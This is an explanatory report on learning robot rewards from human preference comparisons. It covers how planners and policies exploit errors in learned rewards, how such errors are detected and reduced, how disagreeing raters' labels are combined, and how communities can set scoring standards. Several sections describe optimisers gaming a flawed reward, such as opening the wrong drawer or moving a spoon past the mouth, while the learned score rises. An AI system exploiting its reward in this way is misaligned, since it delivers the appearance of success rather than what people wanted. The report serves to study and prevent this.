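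In the worst case, the errors fall exactly on the plans the search favours. In most settings tested, hard search gained more per step on average than a cautious rule. But it lost heavily at its worst steps, and a robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach one.

The 300 human labels for the drawer task were more accurate than the scripted ones but led to the worst result. The cause seems to be 55 pairs that the rater couldn't tell apart. When the researchers labeled all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. Removing 55 random pairs didn't change that result, but when the 55 close pairs were removed, the drawer never opened. A planner choosing among 256 similar plans depends on small distinctions that the rater couldn't make. I would therefore try to resolve near-ties, with a closer camera or a longer look, before collecting more easy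 pairs.

Hard search doesn't always exploit errors in the learned reward. It helped at opening a window no matter how few labels the model had. Increasing the number of scripted labels from 500 to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer task, but hard search still did badly at sliding the plate.

### Signs of a bad reward

The classic sign of an error is a learned reward that keeps rising while people's ratings of the agent stall or fall, as in the three Atari games. Detecting this requires continuing to ask people about the current policy. If 50 comparisons between this week's policy and last week's split evenly, progress may have stopped, but chance alone could move the share to anywhere from about 36% to 64%, so small samples need repeating.

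The true reward can also fall without the learned reward rising. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer runs with scripted labels, the learned reward of the robot's actual behaviour rose sharply as the true reward fell. With human labels, and in the plate task, both rewards fell. The researchers think the planner was pursuing plans that looked good in advance but didn't hold up once it planned again. Human ratings would reveal both kinds of failure, but a chart of the learned reward would reveal only the kind in which it rises.

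Developers can also check for errors by training an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, each from a different random starting point, and looking for behaviour that the models score very differently. Such disagreement often means that the labels don't cover that behaviour. Models trained on the same labels share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, the spread between five models understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

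To find a false cue, developers can change one thing and score the behaviour again. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward responded to each input at every moment. In the feeding task, the reward for moving the spoon backwards stayed positive after the spoon passed the mouth, when it should have become a penalty. With a camera-based model, developers could change the wall colour or move an object the request doesn't mention, and check whether the score changes.

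A robot's success rate can rise even when the learned reward has errors. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using a general reward model that gives high scores to opening the wrong drawer. Success rose by 10 percentage points, and the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer rose by 11. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after the same training.

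Overall accuracy had hidden this problem. The model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that got nowhere and were easy to recognise. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to chance. Developers should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each type of failure.

The most useful test of a learned reward compares its scores with judgements of the behaviour that the optimiser will choose from. Bakshi and Bose's drawer model with 500 scripted labels predicted 88% of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. Their hopping model's correlation was only 0.08 on the labelled recordings but 0.66 on the planner's candidates, so the usual test on labelled data would have favoured the wrong model.

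### Remedies and their limits

Labelling the current policy's behaviour is the best-supported way to find errors in the learned reward. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on recordings from the planner, and the true reward under hard search rose from 504 to 834. A cautious ensemble trained on the same labels reached 975, which beat the copied policy and matched the result from 2,000 labels on old recordings.

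But fresh labels don't remove every false cue. In each round, Tien and colleagues sampled ten recordings from the latest policy, had the scripted labeller compare them with each other and with the old ones, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted held-out labels very well, but the policy was still poor.

A reward model can also fail to learn from new labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes one that researchers first fitted to demonstrations and then tried to improve with preferences. When they switched to preferences, the model's updates shrank to nearly zero. Learning a separate correction on top of the old reward worked much better. When updates do succeed, the policy has to adapt to a changing reward, as *B-Pref* notes. Ibarz and colleagues' results suggest that updating the reward is usually worthwhile despite this difficulty.

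A developer can instead penalise the policy for moving away from one that people already trust. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best new policy multiplies the trusted policy's probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the behaviour's learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

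In the drawer example, 17% of attempts initially succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer, and 69% failed in other ways. Their average scores were 0.64, 0.61 and, by my arithmetic, about 0.18. If every attempt scored the average for its type, a weak penalty of $\beta=0.5$ would give 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, while a stronger penalty of $\beta=2$ would give 20% and 16%. The stronger penalty limits the change, but both outcomes still become more common because they score above the overall average of 0.32.

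Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that developers can run before training. They record the initial policy, label the failures by type, and flag the reward if a bad outcome scores above the behaviour it could replace. For the drawer, that behaviour is all attempts. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It only finds failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has labelled.

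The policy can also exploit the penalty. Tien and colleagues trained a network to recognise behaviour unlike the labelled recordings, then reduced the reward by the network's estimate of the KL divergence. The policy learned to score well on this combined reward too, and its performance got worse. Bakshi and Bose's planner avoids a learned penalty by staying close to the copied policy. It uses 100 ranked pairs of its own candidates to set how hard it searches. The table compares this rule with an ensemble that scores each plan by the average of five models minus their standard deviation. Each cell gives the true reward, with successful runs in parentheses.

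| Method | Drawer, scripted labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, one model | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Search strength set from 100 pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

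The ensemble fixed the failure on the drawer task with scripted labels, where the planner was reaching places on which the five models disagreed. It hardly helped with human labels, where the models agreed but were wrong. The 100-pair rule never failed, but it earned less than the copied policy in every column, and with human labels it led to no search. On the window task, where search was useful, the rule lost some of the gain. The researchers also ranked the 100 pairs by true reward, which a real robot would not have.

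Developers can deliberately add failures to the training data, as DeepMind did by swapping instructions in the Playhouse. For a feeding task, they could record a spoon going past the mouth and label it as worse than one that stops at the mouth. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Each addition covers only a failure that somebody has already thought of, so this method works best after an audit of high-scoring behaviour has found one.

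Early stopping ends training before exploitation takes over. It can work when performance rises and then falls, as it did for running and hopping when Bakshi and Bose increased the strength of the search. For the drawer and the plate with 500 labels, the true reward fell from the start, so stopping early could not have produced an improvement. Luo and colleagues' wrong-drawer failures were already increasing at the first checkpoint they evaluated. Knowing when to stop also requires human ratings or another independent measure, because the learned reward may keep rising after true performance has peaked.

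### Errors that more raters can reduce

With more raters, a majority vote removes many independent, accidental mistakes, but the few that remain may still harm the policy. In Tien and colleagues' tests, a simulated rater who mislabelled just under 3% of pairs clearly harmed the policy, although the reward model still passed its held-out test. Adding more pairs with the same error rate seemed to increase the harm. This suggests having several people label the same pair before adding new pairs, but the researchers didn't compare the two approaches.

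Other errors remain no matter how many raters there are. The scripted labels for the spoon and the spinning arm contained no mistakes, so a thousand careful people labeling the same recordings would have produced the same false cues. Those models needed different recordings or inputs. The robot hand that only appeared to hold a ball needed another camera, and the short-sighted marks in the Playhouse needed a different rule.

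Raters can also share a habit. Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage exploration. The resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, useless movement. Hiring more contractors with the same habit would have made the reward more consistent without correcting it.

The two authors who labelled the drawer clips agreed on all 73 pairs that both could decide, but pooling their labels didn't stop the exploitation. For a model trained on one author's labels, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs when the same author also ranked the 100 pairs used to set the search strength, compared with all ten when the other author ranked them. Correcting the first author's figures for the large number of ties also made the drawer open in all ten runs, so a shared bias may explain only part of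 the failure.

This evidence is weak because it comes from two people and one task, but checking with someone new takes little effort. I would ask people whose labels didn't train the reward to judge the final behaviour, and give them a better view than the original raters had. If they reject what the reward model scores highly, developers should ask them why before treating their labels as corrections, because they may have seen a mistake or may want something different.

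## Combining raters who disagree

Suppose a care company has to choose one walking speed for a robot that serves all its clients. Seventy percent of the clients prefer a fast robot, and each gains 1 unit of welfare if the robot is fast instead of slow. A fast robot frightens the other 30%, who each lose 4 units. Everyone labels honestly and without mistakes.

If the company pools the labels, 70% favour the fast robot. A Bradley-Terry model then gives walking fast a reward advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the trained policy walks fast. Yet average welfare falls by half a unit (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5), because the labels record which speed each client prefers but not how much it matters to them.

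Taking a majority vote before fitting makes the advantage larger. If 15 randomly drawn clients judge each pair and only the majority answer enters the data, fast wins 95% of the votes and its advantage rises to about 2.9. The clients made no errors for the vote to remove, so voting only gives the majority's preference more weight. If the developers had added a hand-written penalty of 2 for spilling a drink, a policy trained on the pooled labels would slow down to avoid a spill, but one trained on the votes would stay fast and spill the drink.

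One uncertain client who picks fast seven times in ten could also produce the same 70/30 split. But given five choices, that client would pick slow all five times only about 2 times in 1,000, whereas 300 of every 1,000 clients in the company's population would pick slow all five times.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. In the speed example, the hidden context is who is answering. It can also be the day of the week, the criterion a rater used, or a lapse of judgement, so the term covers both rater error and differences in preference.

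The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most customers slightly but badly harms the students who need the aid.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such labels ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule based on average wins. If $A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$, the count for option $a$ is

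$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

where an option compared with itself counts as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every other option. The optimiser stops when predicted wins match actual wins (apart from a small penalty on large scores), so options that win more often end up with higher scores.

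The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two options, but with more, the winner can depend on which other options are included. Suppose the company adds two versions of the slow robot, one that halts at every doorway and one that halts and beeps. Everyone prefers the plain slow robot to the halting one, and the halting one to the beeping one. The 70% still rank the fast robot first, and the 30% still rank it last.

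| Robot | Borda count, honest labels | Borda count if the 70% pretend to like plain slow least |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Plain slow | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Slow, halts | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Slow, halts and beeps | 0.20 | 0.38 |

With honest labels, the plain slow robot now beats the fast one, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This result happens to raise average welfare here, but showing two bad versions of the fast robot would have helped the fast one. Developers therefore influence the result by choosing which clips to show, even if they never change a label.

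Another consequence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, is that raters may have an incentive to misreport. In the last column, clients who want the fast robot can get it by claiming to prefer a beeping robot to a plain slow one.

Ratings would avoid part of the problem. If clients reported 1 and −4, a least-squares fit would give the average of −0.5, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show for ratings in general. But this works only if people use the scale the same way.

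Their distributional method still uses comparisons but learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the labels. The researchers tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict without being told which quality each label reflected. Marking down answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers that users had tricked a chatbot into giving.

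The method recovers the spread of scores but not who holds which view. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object that it can't accurately predict a particular user's reward. The method also can't recover from the company's labels how much is at stake for each client, since a client who loses 4 and one who loses 0.4 would both choose slow.

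### Weighting raters by agreement

Even when raters share a goal, some are more careful than others, and a plain vote counts them all equally. Crowd-PrefRL, which Chhan and colleagues tested on simulated raters, gives rater $i$ a weight $v_i$. If $f_i(x)$ is 1 when that rater prefers the first clip in pair $x$ and −1 when they prefer the second, the combined label is

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

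Spectral weighting sets these weights without needing the right answers. If raters err independently, careful raters often agree with each other, while a careless rater agrees with everyone at close to chance. The software records how the labels vary together in a covariance matrix and takes the weights from its lead eigenvector, the single pattern that explains the most shared variation.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. Weights proportional to how far each rater's accuracy is above chance would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first rater then outvotes the other two together, so the combined label is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain majority vote. Estimated weights will be less exact than these.

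Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters. Spectral weighting made fewer errors than majority voting in about 90% of the crowds, and usually fewer than the best single rater. The advantage over majority voting was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and it grew when raters differed more in reliability. The researchers then trained agents on three walking and running tasks with two crowds of 15. Agents trained on spectral labels earned clearly more reward when those labels were about 4 points more accurate than majority-vote labels, but the benefit was minimal when the two were about equally accurate. Chhan and colleagues think small improvements accumulate because each round of labels affects the behaviour in the next.

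The method requires every rater to label every pair, so 1,000 pairs and 15 raters require 15,000 judgements. DeepMind's Playhouse project, which had 1.2 raters per episode, could not have used it. The method also gives high weights to raters who agree with each other, whatever their reason. In the Atari experiments of 2018, some contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and contractors who all shared that preference would receive high weights.

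The weights can also reveal a minority. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Chhan and colleagues trained the robot on the average of the two goals and collected labels on 100 pairs at two points in training. After 25,000 steps, the weights formed two groups, divided near zero. After 100,000 steps, the groups had merged because the robot could now do both at once, so a clip that was good for one group was also good for the other. With groups of 110 and 40 raters, software sorted the raters automatically at the earlier point, and labels combined within each inferred group were wrong at most about 1% of the time.

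The split disappeared harmlessly here because the robot satisfied both groups. But a split could also disappear because the robot has stopped behaving as the minority wants. If the care company trains on the majority's reward, later clips may all show a fast robot. Frightened clients would then have no slow clip to choose, and they might agree with everyone else about which fast clip is smoother. Developers should therefore look early for groups with different preferences and keep showing raters some of the older behaviour.

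Down-weighting can deprive a minority of its say on unrelated questions. Suppose 15 clients vote on whether the robot should play a chime as it approaches. The 11 who like a fast robot favour the chime by 6 to 5, and the 4 who like a slow one all oppose it. In a plain vote, the chime loses 9 to 6. If earlier disagreements about speed have cut the weights of those 4 to zero, the chime wins 6 to 5. If their weights have fallen to −1, it wins 10 to 5, because the formula counts their objections as support.

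### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build such weights into the reward model. Rater $k$ has a trust value $\alpha_k$, and the model predicts that this rater prefers the first of two recordings with probability

$$P_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_1-R_2)}}$$

A positive trust value means the rater's labels are used as given, a value near zero means they have almost no effect, and a negative value means they are reversed. An optimiser fits the trust values and the reward model together. Raters can label entirely different pairs, because all the labels train the same reward model.

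Reversing the sign of every trust value and of the whole reward leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone aren't enough to determine which side is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting all raters with equal trust and the reward at zero. The first updates are an ordinary pooled fit, whose direction depends on which side has more raters. After that, trust rises for raters who agree with the emerging reward and falls for the others.

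They tested this on four simulated raters, 200 times for each mixture. An adversarial rater tends to prefer the worse recording, and a random one favors neither. The table gives the share of runs that found the correct reward.

| Raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

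In the last row, starting at zero made the method reverse the one reliable rater every time. The same boundary appeared with ten raters, where the method found the correct reward in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones and did no better than chance when the two were equal.

Reversing a rater's choices can help a lot when the rater really is adversarial. With one adversary among four simulated raters, a robot arm trained with reversal learned to sweep an object into a target about 85% of the time. The best rival method succeeded about half as often, and ordinary training stayed near zero. A consistent adversary can even help more than a random rater. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, agents earned 533 points with two reliable raters, two random ones and an adversary, and 263 when a third random rater replaced the adversary.

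People can behave like these adversaries without malice, for example by confusing two buttons or thinking they should choose the worse clip. Reversing their labels recovers what they meant. But the clients who prefer a slow robot because a fast one frightens them also consistently disagree with the majority. If the method were trained on the speed labels alone, it would give these clients negative trust and count each of their labels for slow as a label for fast. Every label would then favor the fast robot, whose advantage would keep growing until training stopped.

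To tell the two apart, developers can add pairs on which both groups should agree, such as a robot that delivers a cup and one that drops it. A client who has confused the buttons will get these wrong too, but one who wants a slow robot will get them right. Even then, it would be sensible to ask a rater what happened before reversing their labels.

A single trust value can also be wrong for someone who disagrees with the majority on only one subject. If half the pairs concern speed and half concern dropped cups, a client who wants a slow robot agrees with the majority half the time, so their labels look random. The method would tend to ignore that client's labels on both subjects. Hosseini and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated a rater who reversed only some answers. That rater's trust ended up near zero or slightly positive. They list trust that varies with the situation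 as future work.

A signal from outside the crowd could help settle which raters are right. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate the reliability of simulated trainers while the agent also learns from the task's own score, so the method doesn't rely on the majority alone. In one of their tests, controlling blood glucose in a medical simulator, a program can score the result, but no comparable score exists for how fast a robot should approach someone who is afraid of it.

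### Keeping more than one reward

All the methods above produce one reward, so one group of clients will be disappointed however well the labels are combined. Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, gives the reward model a second input, $z$, which is a short list of numbers describing the user's hidden type. A situation $s$ then has the reward $r(s,z)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies as before. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of one person's labels and estimates a probability distribution $q$ over $z$. Training maximises

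$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\ln P(\text{labels}\mid z)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the estimated type explains the person's labels. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a common starting distribution $p$, which discourages the encoder from fitting a new type to every quirk. The developers then train a policy that also receives $z$, so it can behave differently for different users. The method requires only a record of which labels came from the same person, not ages, diagnoses or other personal details.

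Once the types are known, assigning a new client to one takes very little data. Suppose there are two types in the company's proportions, and each label matches the client's type 90% of the time. A client who chooses slow three times in a row has a 99.7% probability of being the slow type.

Learning the types takes many more comparisons. Chhan and colleagues put the number at 7,500 pairs per user. At the three to five seconds per pair that the 2017 contractors took, each person would need between 6 and 10 hours. Poddar and colleagues report better rewards and task performance in three robot environments, where both the robots and the users were simulated, and improvements of 10% to 25% over existing methods on two language tasks. They also had to rescale the learned rewards, because comparisons don't fix a common scale across users. Even a perfect model of each type therefore wouldn't show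 that one group gains 1 while the other loses 4.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, also fit several rewards but blend them again before training the policy. Their reward model contains four small networks, known as experts although no human experts are involved. Another network, the router, looks at a clip and decides how much each expert's reward should count:

$$\hat r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k(\text{clip})\,\hat r_t^{\,k}$$

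Here $g_k$ is the share given to expert $k$, and $\hat r_t^{\,k}$ is that expert's reward at step $t$. The router receives the clip but not the identity of the person judging it. A clip of a fast robot therefore gets the same score for every client, so PrefMoE can't give the company's two groups different robots.

PrefMoE was trained on labels from real people, unlike the other methods in this section. The labels for locomotion and mazes came from the 100 crowdworkers of *Uni-RLHF*, and those for robot-arm tasks came from 10 annotators. The table compares a model with four experts to an otherwise identical model with one.

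| Tasks | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking (6 datasets) | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (2 datasets) | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The gains are uneven. At opening a door, one expert did better than four, with 80.8% success against 74.7%. For the easier maze, the paper's text says one expert narrowly won, but its results table shows four experts ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

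With labels from only 10 of the crowdworkers, the single-expert model did about as well as the four-expert model on the locomotion tasks. The four-expert model's advantage grew as the number of crowdworkers rose to 100, with the number of pairs held constant. The researchers conclude that the experts capture different preferences. But a larger crowd also brings more kinds of carelessness, which the four-expert model handled better. Each time the researchers flipped another 10% of the labels at random, the four-expert model lost about 3.4 points and the single-expert model lost 6.8. The researchers measured success by each task's programmed score, so the results don't show that any crowdworker got behaviour closer to what they wanted.

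PREC, from Kim and colleagues, trains one policy for each group of users, rather than one for everyone or one for each person. The developer chooses the number of groups. Software assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains all their labels, refits each reward to its group's labels, and repeats. A user's labels also count towards the other groups' rewards, at 5% of full weight, so that a small group's reward doesn't depend on very few labels. Each final reward is then used to train that group's policy.

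Assigning a person to a group takes much less information than fitting a reward to that person alone. In PREC, users label single clips good or bad. If one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 60% and another's gives each 50%, one label hardly distinguishes the groups, but 50 labels are about 9,000 times as likely under the first reward as under the second.

Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users who put different weights on three qualities, which for a four-legged robot were steady posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips, depending on the task, so an experiment used 1,500 or 3,000 labels. When sorting users into five groups, PREC scored 0.54 for separating those with different preferences, where 1 is perfect separation, and the best alternative scored 0.27. With two groups, the methods were nearly equal.

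The researchers then calculated how well the resulting policies served all 30 users. With error-free labels, three or five policies did better than a single pooled policy, 30 individual policies and an adapted version of variational preference learning. This held for average welfare, for the worst-off 30% and for Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls sharply when anyone does badly. The pattern mostly persisted when simulated errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But variational preference learning had only 50 or 100 labels per user in this comparison, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it would do with thousands.

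Grouping users doesn't guarantee that everyone does well. With the four-legged robot, PREC's users averaged 0.47 on a welfare scale from 0 to 1, but the worst-off 30% averaged only 0.17. Real users may also be harder to group than scripted ones, whose preferences always combine the same three qualities. Kim and colleagues plan to test with real people and physical robots next.

A single policy can also take the preference as part of its instructions. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated robot arms on requests such as putting a mug on a table with the handle facing outward. Current policies did poorly on preferences they had not been specifically trained to follow. They could learn them from demonstrations, but conflicting preferences remained difficult. This approach avoids guessing a client's type, but the client has to know the preference and be able to put it into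 words.

### Average welfare, the worst-off group or the majority

If the care company can afford only one policy, it has to decide what the policy should achieve. Suppose clients who like a fast robot have a welfare of 10 with a slow robot and 11 with a fast one, while clients who fear a fast robot have 6 and 2. The gains and losses are the same as before.

| Policy | Average | Worst-off 30% | Nash welfare | Clients who get their preferred speed |
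|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast for everyone | 8.3 | 2 | 6.6 | 70% |
| Slow for everyone | 8.8 | 6 | 8.6 | 30% |
| Each client's preferred speed | 9.5 | 6 | 9.2 | 100% |

Between the two single policies, majority rule selects fast and the other criteria select slow.

The best argument for majority rule is that it uses only the information in the labels. Nobody has to decide how one client's fear compares with another's impatience, and no voter can gain by lying when there are only two options. Majority rule is a good choice when disagreement comes mainly from mistakes, or when everyone has about the same at stake. Neither is true in the speed example, and the same 30% could lose every vote.

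Average welfare reflects how much each client gains or loses. A client who didn't know which group they would belong to could expect to do better with the slow robot, which is a good reason to accept the rule in advance. But the company would need comparable measures of gain and loss, and clients could sway the result by exaggerating. The average can also favour a policy that hurts a minority. If frightened clients lost 2 instead of 4, the fast robot would raise average welfare by 0.1, although each frightened client would lose twice what anyone else gained.

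Putting the worst-off group first makes most sense when people can't avoid the robot or easily tell it to stop, as in a care home. It prevents many small conveniences from outweighing one serious harm. But its result depends on how well off people already are. If the frightened clients had 20 with the slow robot and 16 with the fast one, the worst-off clients would be those who prefer the fast robot, and the rule would select it even though the gains and losses were the same. A very small group could also block a large benefit to everyone else. With real users, careless raters would also be a problem, because someone whose labels fit no policy looks the same as someone whom every policy serves badly.

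Preference labels alone don't provide the numbers needed to apply the average and worst-off criteria. The company could ask clients how many extra minutes they would wait for a slower robot, or let them live with each speed for a week before they answer. It could also let them discuss the standard before anyone rates a clip. Any of these would be more informative than another thousand comparisons between fast and slow.

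Two policies would serve both groups, but the company would have to validate each one. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which US rules class as medical devices that require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating this for every user's policy would be a heavy burden, which is the main argument for keeping only a few policies. In the speed example, adding a second policy raises average welfare by 0.7 compared with a slow robot for everyone. With 1,000 clients, the second policy is worth adding if validating it costs less than the equivalent of 700 units of welfare. A third policy for a handful of clients who want a medium speed would be much harder to justify.

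The benefit also depends on giving each client the right policy. The gain disappears if the software misassigns 37% of each group. Giving a frightened client the fast robot loses 4, while giving the slow robot to someone who prefers the fast one loses 1. The company should therefore assign the fast robot only when it is at least 80% sure that the client wants it. Because only 70% of clients do, new clients should start with the slow robot. If labels are right 90% of the time, a single label in favour of the fast robot raises the probability to about 95%, which is enough to switch.

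## Letting a community set the standard

The care company could let its clients decide what counts as a good robot, as well as asking which robot they prefer. People who rate robots can have very different amounts of influence, even when they use the same rating screen. A rater may only be applying a rubric that researchers wrote, as the Playhouse raters did when they marked a solver down for wandering into another room. A client who chooses a walking speed is stating their own preference, but the company has already decided to ask about speed. Clients have more influence if they decide what the rubric measures, for instance by basing a robot's score on whether the client stays in control rather than on how fast the tea arrives.

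Raters asked for their own opinions may still apply someone else's rubric. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that workers in insecure jobs often put the requester's wishes ahead of their honest view, because a deviant answer can cost them money.

### Four hundred photographs and one lead

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a procedure in which communities decided what the rubric measures. The study scores pictures from image generators and does not train agents to act, so it is evidence about setting a standard but not about robots.

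Three disability organisations took part: one in Kenya for people with vision impairments, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the United States for little people. Each collected 400 photographs showing how its members want to appear, sorted them into three to five themes of its own choosing, such as education or employment, and wrote a description of each photograph. A designated lead in each organisation ran this work and consulted the members.

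The Kenyan organisation for vision impairment represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. Its lead held a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, then visited urban and rural schools and consulted more than 50 members about the photographs. After three months, the lead concluded that pictures should show learners with their hands placed correctly on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates, in a variety of school activities. A picture that did this in a recognisably Kenyan classroom would rate highly even if the generator had drawn the braille machine slightly wrong. Researchers writing their own rubric might well have put the machine's accuracy first.

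The researchers then gave 100 of each organisation's descriptions to three image generators of uneven quality and asked its lead to rate the resulting 300 images from 1 to 5. They had dropped paired comparisons after early trials, because leads couldn't say whether a picture that infantilised a disabled person was worse than one that left out the disability. Leads also couldn't rate representation separately from image quality, so they gave each image one overall rating.

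Finally, the researchers trained a separate copy of Phi-4-multimodal, a fairly small model that reads images and text, on each lead's ratings. Each trained copy, which they call a Community Scorer, takes an image and its description and returns a number from 1 to 5.

### Agreement with the lead

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 new images. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the images in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

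| Scoring method | What it estimates | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and text | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| VQ² | Match, tested by questions about the image | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | Match, as rated by a general model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 | The general public's taste in images | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
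| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without the lead's ratings | Representation of the community | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | The lead's rating | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The HPSv2 row matters most for this report's question. HPSv2 learned from a very large number of people's choices between images, yet it hardly predicts what these leads want. More labels from the general public would probably not have helped.

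The Community Scorers did best in every column. They clearly beat the untrained model in all three communities, but their advantages over LLaVAScore, the strongest ready-made method, were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. Their scores are also modest. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.50 means the scorer orders 75% of pairs as the lead would, and 0.22 means 61%, while guessing would give 50%.

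Training on even a small number of ratings improved on the untrained model, and performance levelled off at around 300 ratings. One community supplied fewer than 300, and its scorer was unreliable. A small organisation that can't spare its lead long enough to supply about 300 ratings may therefore get a poor scorer, and a developer who reports only an average across communities would hide this.

The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only images that scored 4 or more. The untrained model kept 95% to 100% of the images, regardless of quality. The Community Scorers kept 20% to 50% of the images that leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69% to 90% of those rated 4 or 5. If a pool held equal numbers of good and bad images, filtering would raise the share of good ones from 50% to between 58% and 82%, which is a useful improvement but would still leave many bad images.

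### The case for one authorised rater

All of these tests measure how well a scorer predicts the lead's ratings, not whether the lead speaks for the community. To address that question, the researchers rely on the process that came before the ratings. They take their justification from the philosopher Steve Coyne, who distinguishes annotators whose judgement only supplies evidence from those whom a group has authorised to speak for it.

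Deliberation can bring out the reasons behind people's preferences, which pooled labels leave out. In the speed example, the labels recorded which robot each client preferred but not that a fast one terrified some of them. In a workshop, a frightened client can say so, and others may change their minds. Members can also agree on reasons, which a lead can then apply to pictures nobody discussed. A single rater applying agreed reasons should label more consistently than a crowd, so a scorer should need fewer labels. An organisation that picks its own representative also avoids leaving that choice to whoever writes the recruitment advert.

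### Minorities, accountability and drift

A single set of ratings for a whole community contains no record of disagreement within it. An organisation for vision impairment, for example, includes people who are blind and people with low vision, and some of those with low vision may not want a white cane in every picture. If the lead overrules them, the weighting and grouping methods described in the previous section cannot recover their view, because they gave no labels. The researchers suggest that preferences in this community are more varied and complex than in the other two, which may be one reason its scorer did worst.

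Accountability is also weak. The lead consulted dozens of people on behalf of thousands, and the researchers describe no procedure for members to review or overturn a rating. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), who worked with the three leads of the same project, report in *Terms of Care* that two of them belonged to the disability community they represented. The third may have represented members very well, but members have more reason to want a check on someone who doesn't share their disability.

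The researchers reply that the ratings express priorities the lead had already negotiated with members, so asking one person respects the community's own choice of representative. This is convincing for the photographs, which members helped produce and review, but less so for the ratings. The generated images contain failures that no photograph has, and the lead had to decide alone how bad each one was.

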